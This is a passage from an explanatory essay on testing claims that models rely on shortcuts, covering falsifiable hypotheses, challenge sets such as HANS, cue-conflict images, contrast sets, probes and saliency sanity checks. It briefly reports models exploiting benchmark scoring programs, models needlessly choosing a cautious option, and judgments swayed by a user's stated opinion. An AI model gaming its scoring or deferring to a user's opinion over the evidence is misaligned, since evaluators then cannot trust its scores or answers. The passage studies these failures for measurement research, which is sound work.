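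The 3-point margin looks too lenient. When Ravuru and Srivastava had 100 of the rewritten pairs checked, 6 had not kept their correct label. If that is typical, even a perfect classifier could show a drop of up to 6 points. The drops for word overlap are well above that level, but the smallest drops that passed are only slightly above it, at just under 7 points. One pattern ("always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence with "never", "none" or "no" in the second) failed the test on both models, although it raised the odds of "contradiction" tenfold in the data. Its average drop was 7.4 points and the pattern is rare, so it probably failed for lack of statistical significance, which makes the failure weak evidence that the models ignore it.

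Reliance is a matter of degree, and researchers can build it into a model in known amounts. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes 130 object-recognition models, each with an adjustable setting for how strongly it relies on an attribute such as colour or background. Researchers can check a new measure of reliance on models like these because they already know how strongly each one relies on the attribute.

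### What the claim has to name

A critic who wants the claim about the classifier to be testable has to specify eight things.

| Element | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 2 | A retrained classifier takes the place of the one that failed |
| Population of inputs | Sentences like "The tall doctor paid the actor", from fixed word lists | The critic can call any awkward pair untypical |
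| Cue | Every word of the second sentence occurs in the first | Any feature that happens to matter will do |
| Manipulation | Replace a repeated noun with a new one, keeping the right answer "no" | The answer changes because the meaning did |
| Measured outcome | Share of "yes" answers; R | The critic picks whichever measure agrees |
| Threshold | Ten "no" answers in 100 swapped pairs, or R below 0.5 | Every result counts as a success |
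| Rival claim | The classifier works out who did what to whom, and so answers "no" to swapped pairs | Both sides predict the same answers |
| Null model | A classifier that always answers "yes" | A system without the rule passes too |

The model version matters because models change quickly. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, confined his argument to GPT-4 because he found the debate about language models in general too vague. His examples can be evidence about that model, but not about its successors.

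People often say that a model "matches patterns instead of reasoning" without saying what reasoning would look like. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people also handle everyday questions about cause and effect by matching patterns. If so, evidence of pattern matching can't distinguish models from people on such questions, and the critic has to say what a reasoner would do differently.

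Claims about a model's internal parts need the same elements in another form. Lee and colleagues ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. They observe that many proposed features don't meet these requirements, for example because changing one alters several behaviours at once or has different effects on similar inputs. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that researchers express every such claim as a set of components, connections, interventions and numerical outcomes, so that software can recompute the scores. The paper says that a sensible threshold often depends on the case, and it would not impose one on everybody. That is reasonable, but researchers still need to choose a threshold for their own claims.

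### "Uses some shortcut" and "really reasons"

Demonstrating one shortcut proves that the classifier uses some shortcut and refutes the claim that it uses none, but passing tests doesn't settle either claim. A critic should therefore name the shortcut, and a defender should say which shortcuts the tests have excluded. If a claim covers a small enough population, testing every case can confirm or refute it. For example, if the word lists allow only 2,000 swapped pairs, somebody can run all of them and settle how the classifier answers on those pairs.

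Surprisal theory, which holds that people read a word more slowly the less probable it was in its context, has a similar problem. A theorist whose model fails can always look for another one. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), which concerns sentences that lead readers to a wrong first interpretation, suggests making the theory more falsifiable by restricting the probabilities it may use. One could, for instance, allow only probabilities that a model has learned from naturally occurring text.

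The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that whether a model "really reasons" depends first on what the phrase means. One shortcut refutes the claim that the model never uses shortcuts on a stated class of problems, but no failure can refute the claim that it sometimes reasons. Many people seem to mean that the model has a general capacity to reason, and evidence about capacities is harder to interpret.

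*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing a capacity to a model that fails some of the relevant tasks, provided that another plausible explanation accounts for the failures better than a lack of the capacity does. It relies on the distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. For instance, some failures may arise because language models receive text as tokens, which are chunks of characters, rather than letter by letter. This is a legitimate auxiliary assumption as long as somebody tests it. If tokenization causes the failures, the model should do better when the experimenter puts spaces between the letters of each word. If defenders explain away every failure this way without testing the explanation, no evidence could refute their claim that the model really reasons.

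A claim that a whole class of systems lacks a capacity can be refuted by a single counterexample. *Language and Thought* (2025) claims that no AI system built without language can reason well about causation, agency and basic physics, though it concedes that "negative claims are harder to make than positive claims". One such system that reasoned well about all three would refute that claim.

### Strengthening a hypothesis in four steps

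*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) shows how to turn a vague idea about a network's internal parts into a testable one. Its example is feature-selective neurons, which respond much more to one feature, such as curves, than to others. Leavitt and Morcos start with the hypothesis that these neurons are "the foundation" of how deep networks function. They rate this hypothesis as very weak and reject it as unfalsifiable, because nobody can say what it would mean for the neurons not to be the foundation.

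The weak version predicts that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. A network has finitely many neurons, so researchers could refute this prediction by examining them all and finding none that are selective. But finding some would be little evidence that selectivity is important, because a few neurons will look selective by chance, and a network could have selective neurons without needing them.

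A hypothesis rated average makes a causal claim. If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy on test data, then ablating single selective neurons (removing their contribution) should lower that accuracy. The strong version also predicts how the effect varies with selectivity and includes a rival explanation. Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. If the network instead relies on combinations of neurons that jointly represent curves, removing such a combination should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

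The causal versions also need an auxiliary assumption because, as Leavitt and Morcos explain, ablation shows what happens to a network that trained with the neuron present. A network that never had selective neurons might have learned to do without them. In a separate study, they therefore penalised selectivity for particular classes of image during training, and found that networks largely didn't need it and sometimes performed better with less of it. Even the strong version lacks one element from the table, because it doesn't say how close to proportional the fall in accuracy has to be.

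### Pass marks set before the analysis

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, supplies such numbers. He trained a small transformer on strings of three kinds of bracket. At each position the network reports which bracket it sees, how many brackets are still open and whether the string has been valid so far. Before the analysis McCann set four pass marks for a description of what the network had learned:

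- The description's answers and the network's had to differ by less than 0.0001 on average in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
- The weights had to match to within a mean squared error of 0.001.
- The predicted effects of altering single components had to correlate with the measured effects at more than 0.99.
- The predicted losses from ablating single components had to reach the same correlation.

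The network scored 0.000174 on the first measure, which McCann reported as a near miss without changing the pass mark. A pass mark set in advance is useful only if the claim could miss it, and McCann explains that the other three passes mean little. His description was the trained network itself with its parts labelled, so the weights were bound to match, and the method for predicting the effects was mathematically bound to agree with the measurements. When he applied the description to four networks trained from other random starts, three passed on behaviour, but none passed on weights, and the correlations for components fell to between 0.52 and 0.69.

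Even when the thresholds for a test are fixed in advance, other parts of the method can change. McCann replaced the planned method for predicting the effects of components after its predictions correlated negatively with the measurements in three of five networks. McCann reports this replacement and gives a technical reason for it, but describes a change to the training penalty as the project's only deviation from the plan.

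### How to make a claim safe from refutation

If version 2 of the classifier answers "no" to 14 of the 100 swapped pairs, the claim has failed by the rule the critic chose. The critic can still rescue it in several ways, each of which can look reasonable.

If the threshold is chosen after the result is known, the result can't refute the claim, because some threshold will always fit. Here the classifier answered "yes" 86 times, so "at least 85 per cent" fits.

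The critic can also add a rule to the claim. The critic may notice that 11 of the 14 pairs contain the word "judge" and conclude that the classifier relies on overlap except when a pair mentions a judge. That could be true, but it could also be a coincidence. If the critic checks 20 irrelevant features of the pairs, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing to matter, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. The amended claim therefore needs to be tested on new pairs, some that mention a judge and some that don't. A critic who instead adds an exception for every failure ends up with a list of the classifier's past answers, which can't predict its answers on new pairs.

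The critic can also widen the meaning of "shortcut" by suggesting that the classifier may rely on some subtler regularity in word order instead of overlap. But English speakers largely use word order to tell who paid whom, so a shortcut in this sense might be the intended solution. Discussions of language models sometimes broaden the term in a similar way. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) concludes that models trained to reason step by step mimic the desired outputs using "heuristics and complex statistical regularities". *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that models' occasional superiority to people on reasoning tasks is often a sign of overfitting to common patterns. Both also cite errors that models make, so neither argument rests only on how terms are defined. But unless somebody names a problem that complex regularities could not solve, a correct answer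 can't count against either conclusion.

A critic may also say that the classifier "only" uses overlap, weaken this to "partly" after seeing the evidence, and return to "only" in the next conversation. The critic may similarly narrow the population afterwards, for instance by declaring that sentences about judges were never typical.

Some of these choices are hard to spot because they look like routine settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much they matter in the search for circuits, using GPT-2 small and the task of completing sentences with the right person's name. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and turned each resulting circuit into a short standard statement of where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Statements came from 7,561 of the combinations, and two picked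 at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers. When Mahale dropped circuit size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement was still 27.1 per cent. This is one small model and one task, but an analyst who tried several settings there and reported one of them could have supported either the early or the late location.

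Researchers can commit to decision rules and predictions before they see the results. Mahale fixed the decision rules first, drafted an abstract for each outcome and kept a dated log of deviations. Mohammad and Younis did not publish their predictions in advance, but stored them as hashes, short codes computed from a text that no longer match if anyone edits it. They predicted that choosing a model by its reliance on cues would lead to fewer errors than choosing it by its ordinary error rate. This held on new images from two collections, where the chosen model's error fell from 30.4 to 18.8 per cent. They reported that the prediction failed on a third collection.

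### Does exploratory work need any of this?

Many discoveries begin without a hypothesis. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wants research on networks' internal workings to stay "creative, chaotic" and values "wild exploratory experiments", though he also asks for deeper theory. One could go further and argue that a young field shouldn't have to state falsifiable claims at all. Pfungst could not have stated in advance that a horse was responding to a slight jerk of the head, because nobody knew to look for such a cue.

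People do find hypotheses this way, but Pfungst also tested his. After noticing the movement, he made it on purpose, and Hans could have proved him wrong by tapping 13. Leavitt and Morcos similarly allow that an interpretability method may only suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. Someone who browses the classifier's errors and writes "overlap seems to matter here" doesn't need to set a threshold, but someone who tells the company that its classifier only counts words must set one, and can't use the errors that suggested the idea to test it.

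Strict tests can also lead to new hypotheses. Comparisons between separately trained networks failed by margins too large to explain away, which led McCann to his main hypothesis that the networks compute the same function in rotated internal coordinates.

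## Tests that change the input and watch the answer

Someone who suspects a particular shortcut can often test for it without looking inside the model. They change the input so that the shortcut and the intended solution lead to different answers, then record the model's answers. Most of these tests follow one of five designs.

| Design | Change to the input | Result if the model uses the shortcut | Result if it uses the intended solution |
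|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | Remove something the intended solution needs | Accuracy stays well above chance | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Challenge set | Use inputs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer | Nearly every answer is wrong | Accuracy stays high |
| Minimal pair or contrast set | Make a small edit that changes the right answer but not the cue | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
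| Cue conflict | Combine the cue for one answer with the intended feature of another | The answer follows the cue | The answer follows the intended feature |
| Adding or removing a cue | Change the cue but not the right answer, and compare with the original input | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ by one small edit. A contrast set is an item from an ordinary test together with several edited versions of it.

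### Removing what the intended solution needs

The sentence classifier in the earlier example performs natural language inference, a task in which the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. It should be impossible to do this task from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier only on hypotheses, and it labelled about 67 per cent of them correctly in one large collection, where guessing would get about a third. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the correct label, such as using "not" more often in contradictions. As with the X-ray questions, this result shows that a shortcut is available but doesn't show that a model uses it when it also sees the premise.

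*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports a milder test on current language models, which deleted only the nouns or only the verbs. On MNLI, a large inference benchmark, GPT-4o kept 56 per cent of its above-chance accuracy without nouns and 71 per cent without verbs. Mistral Large 3 kept 36 and 50 per cent. These shares depend on the scoring. Without nouns, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65 per cent of the items, up from 38 per cent, and favouring one answer like this lowers accuracy even if the model can still tell the items apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49 per cent of its above-chance accuracy without nouns when the scoring corrected for this, but would have kept 22 per cent otherwise. Some of the remaining accuracy may also be legitimate, since a reader can still compare the verbs, and testing people on the same incomplete sentences would show how much.

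In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) applied the design to CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question explains which things influence which, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment makes recovery more likely. When they removed the background conditions, the explanation of what influences what, or both, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They then removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, and the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

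The small drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person who knew the probabilities but not the causal structure could reasonably assume that nothing else interferes and compare the first two probabilities. That gives the right answer to nearly all the questions about a treatment's average effect. The scores without the probabilities are harder to explain this way, though everyday knowledge would help with questions on familiar subjects.

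CLadder offers a shortcut. A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, scored 87 per cent using only surface features of the text. Four open models that had probably seen little or no CLadder data initially scored between 52 and 64 per cent, and all passed 80 per cent after training on 2,000 examples. Clarke and colleagues infer that the frontier models learned similar patterns from copies of CLadder data in their training text. They can't check this because the training data are not public. But they also found that on CounterBench, a separate test with similar questions, the frontier models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, while the random forest scored 79.1 per cent after training only on CLadder. The frontier models therefore don't seem to rely on the same combination of features as the forest.

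### Sentences that break the overlap rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS to test the suspicion about word overlap. They suspected that models follow three rules for answering "yes", each a special case of the one before. For each rule, the table gives a sentence pair on which it fails and the accuracy of BERT, which was one of the best language models at the time, averaged over five kinds of sentence.

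| Answer "yes" if the hypothesis ... | Premise and hypothesis on which the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctors visited the lawyer"; "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | "The senator near the lawyer danced"; "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
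| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist"; "The actor slept" | 100% | 16% |

All four models in the study were trained on MNLI, where the rules usually work. MNLI's training set has 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. For each rule, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote five sentence templates where the rule works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template.

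BERT got 84 per cent of ordinary MNLI test pairs right. On the HANS pairs where the rules fail, guessing would have scored 50 per cent, but BERT answered "yes" to nearly all of them, as the rules predict. It scored 0 per cent when the subject and object changed places, but 39 per cent on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where a strict overlap rule would also have scored 0 per cent.

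BERT might have failed because the sentences were unfamiliar. To guard against this, McCoy and colleagues chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in the relevant constructions, and nouns that kept the sentences plausible. They also tested people on pairs, and three linguists averaged 97 per cent correct, while 95 online workers averaged 76 per cent. The workers did about equally well whichever answer was right, whereas nearly all of BERT's errors were "yes" answers. When the group retrained the models with 30,000 similar pairs added to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS, so the architectures could handle such sentences.

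Even with these controls, a model that gave the answer "yes" for all short, plain sentences would get the same scores as one that used overlap. HANS has no pairs with a new word, which would separate the two. The rewriting test described earlier partly fills this gap.

A single score for BERT also leaves out large differences between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test pairs, but from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs with the subject and object swapped. In later runs by Ravuru and Srivastava, BERT averaged 9.5 per cent on pairs that break the lexical overlap rule. Training designed to discount the cues they had found raised this to 54 per cent and lowered the MNLI score by about one point, though the results differed widely between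 runs.

Newer work has not shown that the problem is gone. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned baseline models answered "yes" on 94.7 per cent of HANS pairs. Because "yes" is right for only half of the pairs, the models can't have scored above about 55 per cent. A high score from a newer language model would be hard to interpret, because HANS has been public since 2019 and may be in the model's training data.

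### Questions that need two steps

A challenge set for multi-step reasoning has to leave out questions that a model could answer in one step. For example, working out which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born requires finding the year first. But a model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it gives the country without using the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang and colleagues (2025) excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, and questions that models could guess. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

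Pan and colleagues report that performance dropped by nearly a factor of three once the shortcuts were gone, and conclude that much of the apparent reasoning is illusory. But the size of the drop doesn't measure how often models took a shortcut, because names that often occur together tend to be famous, so the separate facts may also be easier to recall. Yang and colleagues' own results are also more mixed. When models knew the separate facts, the best models answered about 80 per cent of questions in which the intermediate fact was a country, but only about 5 per cent of those in which it was a year. Any general claim that models do or don't reason in two steps would therefore be wrong about one of these groups.

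Pan and colleagues describe another study in which the context contained distracting statements. Pretrained models guessed whatever looked plausible, but after further training they retrieved the intermediate fact first.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In 2018 many researchers believed that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, while others suspected that they rely on textures such as fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested networks on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have shape but little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but they had trained on photographs, so they might have failed only because these kinds of images were new to them.

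The group therefore made pictures that look more natural but contain conflicting cues. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to produce 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started only from pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so a failure to recognise the original cat or the original skin could not explain the result. The 97 participants in the experiments saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer.

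When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard network, and between 17 and 43 per cent for the other three networks. These figures leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, which were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

The network could learn to use shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the object, its share of shape choices rose to 81 per cent. They also ran a partial-input baseline with a network that processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot relate distant patches to each other. The right label out of 1,000 was among this network's five best guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs, but for only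 10 per cent of repainted ones. A network can therefore do well on ordinary photographs using small patches alone, but mostly not on repainted ones.

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) objects that the images seemed to contain far more texture than shape, because the texture also fills the background. When the experimenters turned the background white and then gradually restored its texture, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. The 22 per cent therefore partly reflects how much texture the pictures contain. The contrast with people still stands, since they saw the same pictures and nearly always chose the shape.

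Some later models are much closer to people. Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that their largest model chose the shape 87 per cent of the time. It was fair to say that the image networks tested in 2018 went by texture, but that isn't true of every network since.

### Pairs in which the right answer changes

Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to items from ten language benchmarks, usually to change the right answer. Models did up to 25 per cent worse on the edited items than on the originals. The advantage over a separate challenge set is that each edited item keeps most of the wording of an original that the model may have answered correctly.

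Pairs also expose models that give the right answer by default. In February 2026 a question spread online about somebody who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. A model that says "drive" may have taken this into account, or it may just favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate the two by also asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is better. They define selectivity as

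S = p(cautious option | requirement applies) − p(cautious option | requirement removed),

where driving is the cautious option. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always says "drive" scores 0, although it answers every question of the original kind correctly.

The main benchmark has 100 pairs of versions that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a pair stayed in only if at least four agreed on the better option. The table shows six of the ten models.

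| Model | Cautious option when the requirement applies | Cautious option when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

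Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first if the test left out the second question, but it ranks fourth by selectivity. All ten models chose the cautious option when it was unnecessary more often than they missed a requirement. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings were used to choose the pairs.

Scoring only the original kind of question can also hide the harm done by a useless remedy. Li and colleagues tried three prompts, such as an instruction to list the necessary conditions first, on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Another prompt asked the model to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious option unnecessarily 31 percentage points more often, while its accuracy where the requirement applied barely changed. A language model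 used as an automatic grader and told the original requirement marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when the requirement no longer applied.

For seven open models, the group also measured how strongly each preferred walking at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If the need to bring the car determined the answer, the preference for driving should not depend on distance. In all seven models, the preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car shifted the whole curve towards driving, but in six models the shift was too small to make driving the preferred answer at short distances. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, since its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away. Li and colleagues conclude that it weighs distance and the need for the car as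 the other models do. But it answered correctly at every distance, so the evidence for a shared rule comes from how its preference changed with distance rather than from wrong answers.

### Adding a cue and taking it away

Researchers can also plant a cue in the training data and see whether a model comes to rely on it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, did this with a continuous-thought model, which feeds some of its activations back into itself instead of writing out intermediate steps that people can read (a chain of thought). They trained the model on multiple-choice questions in which option C was right about 75 per cent of the time, then tested it on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the options. Accuracy fell only slightly, but C made up about 70 per cent of the model's wrong answers, against about 30 per cent for a model trained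 on the original data.

The effect was larger in questions that required several facts. In some training runs, Zhang and colleagues placed a passage before each question that was about the right answer but did not identify it as the answer. The resulting model scored nearly 100 per cent when the test passage favoured the right answer, 13 per cent without a passage and almost 0 when the passage favoured a wrong answer. A model trained without such passages scored slightly above 60 per cent in all three conditions.

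Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous thought encourages shortcuts. Their model did learn the planted shortcuts, but almost any model might learn to use a passage that always points to the answer. To show that continuous thought was responsible, they would need to compare their model with one trained on the same passages with written steps. The closest comparison they report is between two stages of a single training run. After the first pass through the data, when the model still wrote out its steps, the misleading passages caused about 20 per cent of answers to be wrong in the predicted way. After the second pass, when the model used some continuous thought, this rose to nearly 100 per cent. By then the model had also seen the planted cue twice as many times, which could explain the rise by itself.

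In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) edit the cue both to test a model and to correct its answers. In one task, a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The input ends with a user saying that they think the solution is correct, that they think it is incorrect, or that they are unsure. The researchers fine-tuned six models on data in which one of these opinions accompanied 95 per cent of the incorrect solutions and 5 per cent of the correct ones, then reversed the two shares in the test. Given a correct and an incorrect solution, the models rated the correct one higher only 6 to 8 per cent of the time. Averaging each model's answers over all three opinions raised this to between 68 and 70 per cent.

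In their analysis, a model that has learned the training data perfectly follows the equation

log-odds of "correct" with opinion s = log-odds from the solution alone + λ(s),

where λ(s) is positive if opinion s accompanied correct solutions more often than incorrect ones in training. Changing the opinion and nothing else reveals the difference between two values of λ. This measures the model's reliance on the opinion, and it requires no right answers. But it doesn't reveal either value separately. Matton and colleagues show that the best prediction that ignores the opinion therefore depends on facts about the training data that, in general, nobody can recover from the trained model and unlabelled test data.

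Changing the user's opinion in the input can show that it has a large effect on a model's answer, but doesn't by itself show what the answer should be without it. Suppose the user either approves or disapproves of a solution, and the model gives the solution a 0.9 probability of being correct if the user approves and 0.3 if the user disapproves. If users in the training data approved of 75 per cent of correct solutions and 12.5 per cent of incorrect ones, the best probability that ignores the opinion is 0.6. If they approved of 90 and 30 per cent respectively, it is 0.75. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so a tester can't determine from them which value is right. The tester can recover the right value under further assumptions, chiefly that the model's probabilities for whole texts match the training data. The method also requires someone to have already identified the cue,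 which here is the user's opinion.

### Scores of frontier systems

Similar questions arise about the headline scores of new models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depends on how cheating is counted. If a model gets full marks by exploiting the scoring program, an evaluator could count the run as a success, count it as a failure or discard it. As with the bird classifier, the right choice depends on what the task was meant to measure.

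A model may also have seen the test before. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software, was published in February 2026. It found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so a correct fix for one of those may come from memory. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, so some of the failures were not the models' mistakes.

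### When a failure or a pass has another cause

An edit can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the suspected shortcut. Clarke and colleagues deleted single tokens from CLadder questions. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100 per cent to about 0 over repeated runs. The answer should not depend on that word, so the result shows that the model is brittle, but not which rule it follows. The deletion also leaves the odd fragment "-working" in the question.

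The remedy is to compare the edit with an equally intrusive one that should not change the answer. Li and colleagues stated the hidden requirement openly, for example by adding that the couch was too heavy to carry, and compared this with a control that added a clause of similar length about the couch's fabric cover. The irrelevant clause changed the results by at most 0.023. In the models that had most often missed requirements, the relevant clause improved results by up to 0.16 over the irrelevant one. So the models were responding to the clause's content and not merely to a longer question. CounterBench's abstract variable names may be part of its difficulty, so it needs a similar control before anyone interprets the frontier models' near-chance scores as a lack of causal reasoning.

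Passing a test rules out only the shortcuts that would have caused errors on that test. After McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to BERT's training, it did very well on HANS. In another experiment, they left some kinds of pair out of the added data and tested BERT on those. It scored 0 per cent on passive sentences where "yes" was right, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors". The added data still contained passive sentences where "no" was right, so BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another by learning to answer "no" to every passive.

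Even if a system answers every question correctly, we can't tell from the answers alone how it reached them. A child who adds on her fingers and one who has memorized the addition table can give the same answers.

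## Why a cue that can be seen or decoded may not be used

A list of answers can't show how a model reached them, so people who make shortcut claims often add other evidence. They may publish a heatmap that highlights the cue, report finding it in the network's activations, or quote the model's explanation. Each of these can look the same whether or not the model relies on the cue.

### Heatmaps

An attribution heatmap colours each part of an input by how much it supposedly mattered to the output. Most methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input value changes slightly. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears, which would lead a viewer to conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears.

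In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so a heatmap of the gradient has to change when the weights do. They tested heatmaps for trained networks by replacing the weights with random numbers, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and comparing the heatmaps from before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same can't be showing what the trained network learned.

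Many of the methods failed. Leavitt and Morcos recount that these methods produced nearly identical heatmaps after the network's weights were randomized, and also for networks trained on shuffled labels. Many of the heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any information from a network. People also notice edges, so these heatmaps tend to look sensible.

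In a case like the pneumonia network and the metal token, a method that mostly traces edges would highlight the token whether or not the network used it. To find out whether the network relies on the token, someone has to remove it from the image and see whether the diagnosis changes.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images used. Its experiments used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. The heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. So some heatmap methods can distinguish a cue a network uses from one it ignores, at least when the two are in separate parts of the image. Shape and texture occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap of the cat with an elephant's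 skin could not easily separate them.

If heatmaps revealed the rule a model uses, they should help people predict its answers. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment with questions about images in which heatmaps did not help, and a later study in which they helped only slightly.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's activations. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property.

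A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers label each feature, for example as "negation", by looking at the inputs that trigger it. Unlike with a probe, they don't have to choose in advance which properties to look for.

Both methods can find a cue that has no effect on the answer. A language model's early layers carry a lot of information about the input words, and later layers may use only some of it. A probe of an early layer could detect the word overlap between two sentences even if nothing in the later layers depends on it.

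*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

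The paper reproduces this mistake with BERT. It gives the network random weights, feeds it 300 sentences from film reviews and looks for correlations between the activations and whether a review is positive. Some correlations have p-values below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no connection, so about 5 of every 100 such tests will fall below 0.05 by chance. The paper acknowledges that none of these correlations would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

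That correction would not address the paper's other finding, that a probe on the random network predicts the sentiment with some success. Even with random weights, "wonderful" and "dreadful" lead to different activations, and a probe can learn the difference. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that they produced features that looked interpretable even in transformers with random weights.

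### Comparing a result with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing such findings against null models, which here are networks known to lack whatever the trained network is supposed to have learned. For a probe, the test works as follows:

1. Train the probe on the real network and record its accuracy on new sentences.
2. Make B copies of the network with fresh random weights.
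3. Train a new probe on each copy, in the same way, and record its accuracy.
4. Count the copies whose accuracy is at least as high as the real network's, and calculate

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1).

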